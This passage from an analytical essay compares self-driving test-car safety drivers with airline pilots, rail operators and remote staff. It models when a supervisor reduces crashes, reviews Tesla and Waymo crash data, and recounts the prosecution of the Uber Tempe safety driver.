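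Pilots who were only monitoring reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 43% of the time, compared with 10% when they were busy with another task. They had some control over when they daydreamed. On the approach, where controllers' instructions left gaps between callouts, they did 84% of their daydreaming in the gaps, and it did little harm. On the arrival, which had fewer gaps, they made 68% of callouts before reporting stray thoughts, compared with 91% before reporting that their minds were on the flight. A safety driver in a city has few such gaps, because a hazard can appear at any moment.

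The most useful result for road testing is that pilots' minds wandered at 41% of the checks when they were monitoring and 21% when they were officially responsible for flying. With the automation at its highest setting, the two roles are almost the same, because both pilots mainly watch the automation. Casner and Schooler suggested that the monitoring role itself may make a pilot feel less involved. If this holds in cars, a safety driver who thinks of the job as driving may stay more attentive than one who thinks of it as watching, and a second crew member may be less attentive than the person at the wheel.

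One miss in four would be too many for a safety driver, even in the old Google car. But forgetting to announce an altitude is much less serious than failing to brake for a cyclist, and it may be easier to do. The other pilot in the simulator worked for the researchers and had instructions not to volunteer help, so a real crew might have caught some of the lapses. The study is good evidence that experience doesn't prevent inattention, but its miss rate can't be applied to safety drivers.

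### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation agency, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots at the controls at 35,000 feet. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the co-pilots took over and raised the nose.

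The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift. In less than a minute it had left the conditions in which it could fly normally. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later.

The false speed readings lasted about a minute at most, and nothing else was seriously wrong with the aircraft. The standard response was to hold a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings recovered. The aircraft carried three sets of probes in case one failed, but the same ice affected all of them. Air traffic control didn't help either, because the crew's last radio contact was 35 minutes before the emergency.

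### Asiana 214

Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. Three of the 291 passengers died. The weather was clear, but the radio signal that normally guides aircraft down to that runway was off for maintenance, so the pilot had to judge the descent by eye, using lights beside the runway as a guide.

According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying chose an autopilot mode that he expected to bring it down faster. The mode made the aircraft start to climb instead. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the automatic throttle into HOLD, a mode that doesn't control speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

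At 500 feet the aircraft was at the right speed but descending at about 1,200 feet per minute with its engines at idle. Asiana's procedures required the crew to abandon the landing if the approach wasn't stable by then. They continued, realised at about 200 feet that they were low and slow, and didn't try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. At 1,200 feet per minute, descending from 500 to 100 feet takes about 20 seconds.

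### Monitoring, modes and manual skill

Both accidents show that a person can fail as a monitor without being bored. They are poor examples of pilots who stopped paying attention, though people often cite them that way. The Air France co-pilots were awake, frightened and overloaded. The one who wasn't flying told his colleague several times to descend, but his corrections were imprecise and his colleague did too little in response. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither of them mentioned it. At San Francisco, the NTSB attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation. A camera that checks for drooping eyelids wouldn't detect most of these causes.

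Mode confusion means being wrong about what the automation is currently doing. The Asiana pilot believed the throttle was holding his speed. The system's logic was hard to understand, even for a professional. According to NTSB slides, the throttle would have resumed controlling speed if the crew had switched off both flight directors, which display steering guidance, at the same time, but they switched them in an order that always left one on. Robert Sumwalt, then a member of the NTSB, said the pilot expected the aircraft to do something "that it wasn't designed to do", according to AOPA, an American pilots' association. The Volvo employees who watched their car drive into an obstacle made much the same mistake.

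The Air France crew also received misleading signals. When the autopilot disconnected, the flight controls switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One co-pilot announced the change, but the BEA thought its implications were hard to understand. The stall warning then stopped when the stall was deepest, because the computers rejected angle measurements at very low speeds. When the co-pilot finally, and correctly, lowered the nose, the speed readings returned and the warning started again. In a test car, a display that goes blank when the software loses track of a pedestrian could similarly mislead a driver.

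Lack of manual skill was a separate problem. The Air France co-pilots had never trained to fly by hand or handle unreliable airspeed at high altitude, so they had never acquired this skill. According to Hart in *What Can Self-Driving Cars Learn From Aviation?*, the Asiana pilot usually used the autopilot for approaches, and his manual skills had degraded. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an expert who said the pilot had never attempted a visual approach in a real 777 without the guidance signal.

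Manual skills may decline less than these cases suggest. In tests of manual flying, the 16 pilots in the simulator study had mostly intact control of the aircraft and scanning of the instruments. A safety driver is even less likely to forget how to brake. But few motorists have practised an emergency swerve at 45 mph, so a driver in an emergency may, like the Air France crew, need a skill they were never taught.

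The BEA concluded that aviation's safety procedures relied on crews to steady the aircraft first, then quickly diagnose the fault and find the right checklist, but that a profound surprise can take away both abilities at once. Estimating a safety driver's reliability step by step can therefore be misleading, because noticing, deciding and acting can all fail for the same reason.

### How aviation responded

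Airlines and regulators changed equipment, training and procedures, sometimes after missing earlier chances. Air France had begun replacing the model of probe that iced up, and had modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. The Associated Press found that Airbus had known of problems with the probes since at least 2002. The BEA also found that crews had repeatedly not followed the procedure for unreliable airspeed in earlier incidents, none of which ended in disaster, and that the industry's reporting systems had failed to identify the problem.

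In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter. The presiding judge said a lower court had overlooked the chain of causes in which the pilots acted, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026). Both companies said they would appeal.

The BEA recommended that pilots regularly practise flying by hand and recovering from stalls at high altitude. It also wanted training to include real surprises, because crews knew the usual simulator exercises in advance. American rules that took full effect in 2019 require airline pilots to practise full stalls and manual flight with unreliable airspeed in a simulator.

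After the San Francisco crash, the NTSB asked Asiana to reinforce the procedures for announcing changes to the autopilot settings, so the other pilot would know about them. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the NTSB also wanted crews to fly manually more often. Asiana added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now requires a pilot at the controls who isn't flying to carry out the monitoring tasks in the airline's procedures. In guidance from 2017, the FAA advised airlines to define those tasks and train pilots in them, and listed things that make monitoring harder, including time pressure and a poor understanding of the autopilot's modes. Its 2022 guidance makes both pilots responsible for the aircraft's path, however much of the flying is automated, and encourages airlines to let pilots practise manual flying.

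Hart credits voluntary cooperation with an 80% fall in the American airline fatality rate since the mid-1990s. Airlines don't compete on safety, so they tell one another about their mistakes. It's hard to separate the effect of this sharing from that of better training, aircraft and warning systems. The lower fatality rate also doesn't show that airlines have solved the monitoring problem, because the pilots in Casner and Schooler's study still missed a quarter of their callouts more than 40 years after the Everglades crash.

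Outside inspections give a limited picture of how crews work. Around the time of the accident, French inspectors carried out about 80 inspections a year at Air France, which operated 350,000 flights. Crews knew what the inspectors wanted to see and generally behaved accordingly. A self-driving car company that assesses its drivers mainly by having a supervisor ride along is likely to have the same problem.

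### How test pilots work

A safety driver has more in common with a test pilot than with an airline pilot, since both supervise unfinished machines. A flight-test programme starts on the ground, with calculations, simulators and rigs that run the real hardware. The first flights stay well within the speeds and altitudes that engineers expect the aircraft to handle, and later flights extend that range in small steps. To check for flutter, a vibration that can tear off a wing, the pilot flies slightly faster than before and deliberately shakes the structure. Engineers compare the vibration with their predictions before approving the next increase in speed.

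The pilot in a flight test follows written cards that set out each manoeuvre, its limits and the conditions for stopping. Engineers watch live data from the aircraft and can call off the test by radio. A second aircraft may fly alongside to look for damage that the pilot can't see. American rules confine flight tests to areas over open water or sparsely populated land, with light air traffic.

This method avoids much of the attention problem because the pilot knows when the danger is greatest. A risky manoeuvre may last only a few seconds, and the pilot has rehearsed both the manoeuvre and the escape from it. A safety driver on a public street may go weeks without a dangerous error and can't know when or where the next one will happen.

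Car companies can't copy all of this. In *Driverless Motor Vehicles*, Hart (2021) writes that aircraft simulators are often realistic enough to replace tests of automation in the air, but like Rajkumar, he thinks companies have to test cars on real streets. He expected street testing to lead to crashes sooner or later because people monitor reliable systems badly. Uber had hired him as a consultant to help it resume testing after the Tempe crash, so he had a reason to present the crash as a problem for the whole industry.

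Companies could still adopt the gradual steps. A car might start at 25 mph on a few quiet streets and go faster or enter heavier traffic only after meeting targets set in advance. It could drop back a step after a major software update. Uber's return to the road, on a one-mile loop at low speed, looked much like the start of such a programme. The steps limit the harm from an error and give the driver more time to react, though they can't keep bystanders away as flight-test rules do.

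### The 2009 Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic control hit the back of a stopped train, killing the moving train's operator and eight passengers. The system sent an electrical signal through each section of track and registered a section as occupied when a train's wheels interrupted the signal. A faulty circuit made the stopped train's section appear empty, so the automation accelerated the train behind it towards the maximum speed for that stretch of track.

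An alarm sounded in the control centre when the stopped train vanished from the display. But the same alarm went off several hundred times a day, Hart writes, so staff largely ignored it. The operator of the approaching train got no alarm and applied the emergency brake when she saw the train ahead, but too late.

In its 2010 report, the NTSB blamed the faulty track circuit and the transit authority's failure to routinely use a test that could have found the fault. The authority had developed the test after trains nearly collided in 2005. The NTSB also criticised the authority's weak safety culture.

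The operator did what a supervisor should do as soon as she could see the need, so of these cases the crash is the clearest example of a problem that better attention couldn't have solved. A supervisor would face a very similar problem in a test car that failed to detect a stationary lorry round a bend. An independent system for detecting obstacles could help in both cases.

### Dead man's handles and vigilance devices

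Railways have long used devices to check that a driver is still able to drive. The oldest type is the dead man's control, a handle or pedal that applies the brakes when the driver releases it. This protects passengers if the driver collapses, though a slumped body can sometimes hold a pedal down, and a driver staring into space can keep holding a handle indefinitely.

A vigilance device, which American railways call an alerter, requires the driver to act repeatedly. If the driver doesn't touch any of the main controls for a certain time, a light and then a buzzer come on. The train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button or moves a control. Normal driving resets the timer, so a busy driver seldom hears the buzzer.

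American rules for locomotives set the time between checks on the engineer's alertness, in seconds, at about 2,400 divided by the track speed in miles per hour. At 60 mph, that is 40 seconds, and the train covers two-thirds of a mile between checks, as it would at any speed under this formula. That interval is reasonable on a line where signals keep trains far apart, but at 45 mph it would let a safety driver go 53 seconds without a check, even though an error may leave less than two seconds to act.

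Shortening the interval to two seconds would make the job unbearable, and the driver would soon press the button without thinking. Train drivers can develop this habit even at the longer intervals. Waymo's questions about driving conditions are harder to answer by habit.

The automatic braking is worth copying. A vigilance device stops the train when the driver doesn't respond, whereas some cabin cameras only alert a supervisor. Koopman proposes that cars also stop when the driver doesn't respond, though stopping safely is harder on a road than on a railway, where the signals should hold back the train behind.

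### Which lessons apply to test cars

The airlines' safety record is poor evidence that safety drivers will succeed. Airliners have two trained pilots supervising mature equipment, usually with time to spare, while controllers keep other aircraft away. In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of a US Airways jet, and its pilots landed it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived. The pilots had never trained for such a landing, but the loss of both engines was impossible to miss, and they had more than three minutes to choose what to do. A safety driver who must notice an error that triggers no alarm and brake within two seconds has neither an obvious warning nor time to weigh options.

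The air accidents don't show that safety drivers will fail either. The Air France crew had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in the dark, while the driver of a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian usually needs only to brake. Investigators also study the flights that crash, and Hart points out that nobody knows how many automation failures pilots noticed and corrected in time, so we can't work out from a list of accidents what share of failures pilots miss.

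The finding that skilled people still have lapses also applies to safety drivers, as do several ways of limiting the damage. A company can make the person at the wheel responsible for driving the car, and have the car announce every change of mode. It can stage errors on a test track without telling drivers when to expect them. It can also collect reports of near misses before a similar event ends in a crash.

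Sharing those reports between companies would be harder. Hart doubts that the car industry will match the airlines' openness, because carmakers advertise their safety and have a commercial reason to keep what they learn to themselves. Test fleets might be an exception if regulators required companies to report errors that safety drivers missed as well as takeovers. One company could then warn the others about a hazard even if nobody had been hurt.

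## When a safety driver stops adding safety

A safety driver who catches fewer errors as the software improves may still be worth having, since an empty car has nobody to catch any. Three rates decide the matter. Let e be the number of dangerous errors the system makes per mile, meaning errors that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in. Let p be the share of those errors that the driver catches, and let h be the number of crashes per mile that the driver causes, for example by swerving when the car would have coped. The crash rate with a driver aboard is then

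e(1 − p) + h

Suppose a car with nobody aboard crashes e times per mile. If a safety driver prevents a fraction p of those crashes and causes h others per mile, the driver makes the car safer as long as pe is greater than h.

### Better software and more crashes

In this example with invented numbers, the driver never causes a crash, so h is zero. An early prototype makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and the driver catches 99.9% of them, so the car crashes once every million miles. Later the software makes only one error every 100,000 miles, but the driver has got used to watching it succeed and catches only 70%. The car now crashes once every 333,000 miles, about three times as often as before, even though the software makes one-hundredth as many errors.

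The driver's miss rate has risen 300-fold, from 0.1% to 30%. The driver would have had to catch 90% of the later errors to keep the crash rate from rising. Templeton calls this stretch of development the "valley of danger," and Gerdes had the same thing in mind when he said that cruder systems kept people alert.

The decline in safety eventually reverses as the software improves, because a driver can't miss more than all of its errors. Once the software makes fewer than one dangerous error per million miles, the car is safer than the early prototype was with its excellent driver, even if the driver is now asleep.

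The share of errors caught could also fall even if drivers stay fully attentive. Engineers fix the errors they see most often, and drivers can anticipate many of these, such as hesitation at a familiar junction. The remaining errors are probably more sudden and unusual, which makes them harder to catch. Monitoring the driver's eyes with a camera wouldn't stop this decline.

The later car still needs a driver, because without one it would crash once every 100,000 miles. But testers should add other safeguards as the software improves, and should not treat fewer takeovers as proof that the test has become safer.

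### Two different tests for removing the driver

Now suppose that the driver also causes one crash every 5 million miles. The figures are again invented.

| Miles per dangerous error | Share the driver catches | Crashes per million miles, driver aboard | Crashes per million miles, nobody aboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.2 | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 70% | 3.2 | 10 |
| 1 million | 50% | 0.7 | 1 |
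| 10 million | 30% | 0.27 | 0.1 |

The safety driver does more harm than good only when the car makes as few as one error every 10 million miles. But if ordinary motorists on the same streets crash about four times per million miles, a car that makes one error per million miles is already safer than they are without a safety driver, even though a safety driver would still prevent crashes. A company that removes its safety drivers at that point can truthfully say that its cars are safer than human drivers, but it will have more crashes than if it had kept them.

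That may be defensible. A driver who works 2,000 hours a year at an average of 15 mph covers 30,000 miles, so at one error per million miles it would take about 110 years of full-time work to prevent one crash. Few people would consider that a good use of a driver's time, especially if the crash is minor. The formula treats all crashes alike, though, so a company should repeat the calculation for serious injuries.

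A company can work out whether its drivers are helping without knowing e or p separately. After each takeover, engineers can simulate what the car would have done without it. They can then estimate pe from the takeovers that prevented a crash, and h from the crashes that followed a takeover and that the software would have avoided. Waymo said its 2018 collision with a motorcycle was a crash of the second kind. Both estimates depend on the company's own simulator, and a company that wants to stop paying drivers has a reason to trust a simulator that makes the software look safer than it is.

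Outsiders have much less information. Test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV, and the companies had to report takeovers made because of a technology failure "or other concern". That wording includes many precautionary takeovers, so the count probably greatly overstates pe.

### Tesla's monitored cars in Austin

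The best-known American fleet with safety monitors aboard is Tesla's in Austin. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or Level 2 systems, so that the federal road safety agency learns of them promptly. By February 2026, Tesla had reported 14 crashes in Austin since the service opened in June 2025, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026). Two of them, in July and October 2025, caused minor injuries.

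Calculating a crash rate requires mileage, which Tesla published only occasionally. Fortune (2026) reported that the fleet had covered about 700,000 paid miles by November. Electrek extrapolated that trend to roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January and estimated one crash every 57,000 miles. Grzelewski (2026) repeated the estimate in *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* and put the rate at nearly four times that of human drivers. An earlier estimate in TechSpot, based on nine crashes in about 500,000 miles, was almost the same. TechSpot compared it with one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles for American drivers, or one every 200,000 miles after allowing for unreported crashes.

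These comparisons are less reliable than they look, because companies must report bumps that a motorist would never mention to the police. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports on 736 crashes of Level 4 vehicles between 2021 and 2024 for *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. They also calculated that human drivers in Austin have 3.48 police-reported crashes per million miles on non-freeway roads.

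Tesla's 14 crashes in 800,000 miles come to 17.5 per million, five times the Austin figure for human drivers. If only 22% were serious enough to report, the rate drops to about 3.9 per million, close to the human rate. The true share is probably higher than 22%, because the agency raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before Tesla's service began. But the 800,000-mile estimate leaves out any miles the cars drove without a paying rider, and counting them would lower the rate. The public figures are therefore not enough to tell whether the monitored cars crashed about as often as ordinary motorists or several times as often.

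The crash figures are even weaker evidence of how well the monitors perform. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* pointed out that monitors had prevented "an unknown number of crashes". A poor crash rate could therefore come from bad software and vigilant monitors, or from decent software and monitors who seldom caught anything. Crash reports also include collisions that other drivers caused and no monitor with a stop button could have prevented.

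Adding people to supervise a car also adds ways to crash, and remote Tesla employees have caused at least two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes both, drawing on reports that Tesla had at first asked the agency to keep confidential. In July 2025 a monitor asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up, drove over a kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both crashes belong under h if one counts the remote operator as part of the supervision.

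### After the monitors left

Tesla began removing monitors from some of its cars on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, divides the 43 crashes reported by November into 19 with a monitor aboard and 24 without. The driverless crashes began in May, with three a month through July, then nine in August and six in September. By September, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles.

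That is about one crash every 80,000 miles without a monitor, compared with an estimated one every 57,000 with a monitor. With so few crashes, the gap could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the monitors made things worse. The two mileage figures also come from different kinds of estimate, the software changed in between, and Tesla presumably removed the monitors first where it trusted the cars most.

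Judging by Tesla's own mileage, crashes grew more slowly than miles, contrary to what the newsletter argued. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reported that in July the company's AI chief gave a total of 380,000 driverless miles. The nine crashes up to the end of that month work out at roughly one every 40,000 miles, and the 15 in August and September at roughly one every 100,000. This is mildly encouraging for Tesla, though the July claim of "zero notable incidents" evidently left out crashes the company did not consider notable.

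Tesla's later claims need the same care. In its safety report, the company counts zero people injured by a robotaxi over 3.1 million driverless miles to 18 October, and estimates that human drivers would have had about nine injury crashes over that distance. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the injury count includes only collisions in which the robotaxi made first contact. But the federal data include a September report from Dallas, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, of a robotaxi that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. One of its two riders said they had sought medical care. The injury was minor at most, but Tesla's count would not be zero if it included this case.

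Across the 43 reports, the median speed before the crash was 1 mph, and none of the crashes happened on a highway, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026). The more serious crashes involved Tesla's cars with test drivers. Four of the eight crashes involving the two-seat Cybercab were in the robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less. The other four involved versions with a steering wheel, pedals and a person supervising, according to Loynds's *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (2026). One of those cars was travelling at 53 mph, and two of the crashes caused injuries.

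Tesla sends its supervised cars to places where it doesn't yet run driverless ones, including faster roads and new cities, so comparing outcomes alone can't show that test drivers are dangerous. A company uses safety drivers where it trusts the software least, so supervised cars should have worse crashes even if every driver does a good job. The same bias affects any comparison between a company's supervised and driverless fleets.

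### Waymo's driverless record

Waymo has by far the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel, with 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Waymo calculates that over those miles its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death.

The IIHS study is the better evidence, since its researchers don't work for Waymo. They removed duplicate reports, left out incidents that happened off public roads or with the automation off, and had at least two of the three authors agree on how to classify each crash. That left 64 reportable Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and slightly higher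 in Austin, where the cars had driven too few miles for the figure to mean much.

The size of Waymo's apparent safety advantage depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use the IIHS figure of 1.27, which averages over a whole urban area. Waymo adjusts for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the streets where its cars spend most of their time, which tend to be busier. Both choices are reasonable, and Waymo comes out ahead on either, but the human benchmark behind a claim of "90% fewer" crashes could have been five times smaller. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) argues more generally that companies report their data too inconsistently for a common yardstick to exist.

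Another reason for caution is that nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Human averages also include drunk and distracted drivers, and Teoh and colleagues note that doing better than those averages doesn't by itself make a car safe.

Waymo's record shows that software can become safe enough to drive without a safety driver, at least in some cities. But Waymo reached this level after years of testing with safety drivers aboard, so its record doesn't show that it could have skipped that stage.

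The record also doesn't show how well those drivers did. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts 89 reportable Waymo crashes in all, which leaves 25 in supervised operation. Nobody outside the company can turn the 25 into a rate, because Waymo publishes its driverless miles but not its supervised miles. Teoh and colleagues recommend that regulators require every company to report supervised and driverless miles separately, by month and place. That change would probably do more than any laboratory study to show what safety drivers achieve.

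### Injuries to the drivers themselves

The formula counts crashes, so it leaves out injuries that happen without one. TechCrunch obtained records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the American workplace safety regulator, on test drivers at Waymo and at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The records show at least 24 injuries, including whiplash and sprains, from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, according to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026).

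One Waymo test driver had a hand on the steering wheel when the car unexpectedly reversed. The wheel spun, caught his hand and bent it until he heard a crack. Another driver was off work for 175 days after his or her car braked hard for children in its path. At Zoox, test drivers said the company's modified Toyota Highlanders were still braking too hard in July 2026, often for things that weren't there. One employee said the whole system sometimes shut down, which made the car brake abruptly even at high speed.

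Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers* notes that the injuries rose as the companies drove more test miles in more cities. The rise therefore doesn't show that the cars got rougher. The total of 24 injuries is small compared with the millions of miles that test fleets cover each year, but a company should still count them when deciding whether a driver is worth having, particularly late in development, when the driver prevents very few crashes.

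The case of the children is awkward because the car seems to have done the right thing. Hard braking protects people in the road but puts the driver at some risk. A driver who keeps a hand close to the wheel to take over quickly is also at more risk when the wheel moves by itself.

### Independent braking

An emergency braking system with its own sensors and computer is the most direct substitute for a person, because it acts in a fraction of a second and doesn't get bored. If it stops the car for a share b of the errors that the driver misses, and causes f crashes per mile by braking when it shouldn't, the crash rate becomes

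e(1 − p)(1 − b) + h + f

The hypothetical car makes one error every 100,000 miles, and its driver catches 70% of them. With h and f still at zero, that leaves 3 crashes per million miles. Automatic braking that prevents half of those crashes would cut the rate to 1.5. To match that without the braking, the driver would have to catch 85% of errors, and the research on breaks, alerts and training gives no reason to expect an improvement that large.

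The drawback of independent braking is false braking, the term f. Zoox's test drivers have experienced it, and a car behind may not stop in time. Uber switched off the Volvo's automatic braking partly because two systems might give conflicting commands, a problem its engineers later solved. Independent braking also does little about a car that swerves into the next lane. But of all the alternatives, it best suits the errors people handle worst, those that come without warning and leave only a second or two to react.

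### Following cars and remote staff

Putting the monitor in a following car adds risk, because that car can crash too. If its driver has the average human crash rate in the IIHS study, it adds about four reportable crashes per million miles. That may be worthwhile behind a prototype that makes ten dangerous errors per million miles, provided the follower can stop most of them. Behind a car that makes only one, the following car causes more crashes than it could prevent. A careful professional would do better than average, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion for mature software.

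Remote staff don't add to road traffic. Waymo told US senators, in testimony quoted by Futurism, that its remote staff only advise and its cars stay in charge of the driving. Senator Ed Markey objected that these workers, some of whom are abroad, could be getting outdated information, and that the connection could be open to attack. Outdated information matters less, though, when the car can reject a bad suggestion.

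An operator's distance from the car matters a great deal when the operator is steering. Motorhead found that Tesla's remote operators had crashed five robotaxis by November 2026, but found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. One of the five was in Houston, where Tesla had about three active cars that summer. Electrek (2026) observed that without the written account, the Houston crash would have looked like an ordinary 2 mph scrape caused by the software.

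In four of the five cases, the robotaxi had already stopped or couldn't go on, so remote driving did not protect against sudden errors. Crashes during remote driving have happened at low speed. A company could reduce them further by capping remote driving at walking pace and leaving the car's own collision avoidance on.

### Testing without risk to the public

Closed tracks, simulators and software that runs without control of the car all aim to lower e before anyone outside the company is exposed.

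A test track is good for measuring known hazards. If a car stops for a dummy 300 times in a row, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time in that exact set-up. But a 1% failure rate would be terrible for something as common as a pedestrian crossing the road, so 300 perfect stops don't show that the car is safe enough. Each new combination of light, weather and clothing also needs its own tests.

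Simulation lets engineers test the combinations easily, by taking one error from the road and varying it hundreds of times. Volvo did this on a smaller scale when it studied the Tempe crash. The limits that Rajkumar described still apply.

Shadow driving, in which the software runs without controlling the car, removes the vigilance problem because the person is driving rather than supervising. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day cover 100,000 miles in ten days, so the fleet should encounter an error that occurs once every 100,000 miles about three times a month, though engineers still have to recognise it in the recordings.

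Thorough testing off the road leaves the safety driver with fewer real errors to learn from. Bainbridge's advice about training people to supervise successful automation therefore applies, and a company that has done this testing should stage more faults for its drivers.

### Stopping safely without help

A driverless car has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, usually by stopping, but this doesn't help with a hazard it hasn't detected. Stopping is also not always safe. The Waymo cars stranded in San Francisco's intersections during the 2025 blackout were a small-scale example.

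A worse case occurred in San Francisco in October 2023. Another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her underneath. Cruise soon halted its driverless operations. A person in the driver's seat would very likely have realized that someone was under the car, or at least have got out to look.

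That is an argument for human judgement after a crash, when there is time to think and vigilance isn't needed. A remote worker with a good view could supply the same judgement if the car had to wait for approval before it moved. Waiting in a traffic lane is also risky, but after the car has hit a pedestrian, it is clearly less risky than moving.

### Aurora's observer

Companies sometimes decide who rides in the vehicle for reasons other than estimated crash rates. Aurora, an American developer of self-driving lorries, began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel in spring 2025. Within weeks it again had a person in the driver's seat, an observer who had already been riding in the back on some trips. Chris Urmson, its chief executive, wrote in a company blog post that May that PACCAR, which built the lorries, had requested the change because they contained some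 prototype parts. Aurora agreed, although Urmson wrote that it was confident the lorries could operate safely without a person aboard.

Aurora said the observer was not a safety driver. The automated system remained responsible for all of the driving, including pulling over if something went wrong. An observer with those instructions should catch few sudden errors, so p is close to zero, and should cause few crashes, so h is also close to zero. With both values that low, the formula gives almost the same result with or without the observer.

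A person in the driver's seat at 65 mph who sees the lorry drifting towards a barrier will probably grab the wheel, whatever the job description says. Unlike a safety driver, they will have had no duty to watch the road, and they may have only a second or two to work out what is happening. PACCAR may have had good engineering reasons for its request, or may have wanted a human in the seat in case one of its parts failed in public. Either way, a company that puts someone within reach of the controls should decide beforehand whether it wants that person to use them, and train them accordingly.

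## Who answers when the monitor fails

When people ask who was responsible for a crash, they may be asking who caused it, who could have prevented it most reliably, or whom the law should punish or make pay. These questions can have different answers. A safety driver may cause a crash by breaking a rule even though the company had far more chances to prevent it, and an insurer may have to pay even if nobody committed a crime. After the Tempe crash, a prosecutor, a grand jury and the NTSB each answered a different question, and people can easily mistake any one of their answers for a full account of who was responsible.

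### From Uber's clearance to the driver's indictment

Tempe police concluded in 2018 that the crash would not have happened if the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching the road. They referred the case to the Maricopa County Attorney's Office for possible charges, including manslaughter. That office had once partnered with Uber, so it passed the decision to neighbouring Yavapai County, according to DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West*, a law review article on testing in Arizona.

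In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber as a corporation and returned the case to Maricopa County. Wamsley noted in *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car* that prosecutors could still charge individual managers or employees, and that people could still sue the company. Bryant Walker Smith told her that the letter did not exonerate Uber and said little about developers' liability in future crashes.

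Uber had settled with Herzberg's family ten days after the crash. Her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe over a brick path near the crash site, which they said was designed for pedestrians to cross there. The city later removed the path.

A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in August 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, as DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reported. To convict her, prosecutors would have had to show a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in the same situation.

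Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to a grand jury. In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, they argued that prosecutors had let the jurors compare her with someone driving an ordinary car, when the right comparison was with someone monitoring an automated one. This is a good point, because a supervisor may reasonably take longer to react than a driver, though a reasonable supervisor would still look at the road.

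They also argued that distraction can't be a gross deviation from reasonable care if it is a typical effect of automation. This argument is much weaker, because a jury can find a speeding motorist grossly careless even though many motorists speed.

### The dispute over the two phones

A detective told the grand jury that Vasquez had looked towards her right knee at least 166 times, sometimes smiling or laughing, and that she was watching *The Voice* on a phone there. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to the prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) replied that he had confused two phones. They said the phone near her knee was her work phone, which did not have the streaming app. Her personal phone was on the passenger seat, playing the programme's sound through the car's speakers, and Uber allowed its drivers to listen to shows. They said she was looking down at messages from headquarters,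 which Uber required its drivers to follow while the car was moving.

Prosecutors answered that she could present this account at trial and that a grand jury did not have to hear every alternative theory.

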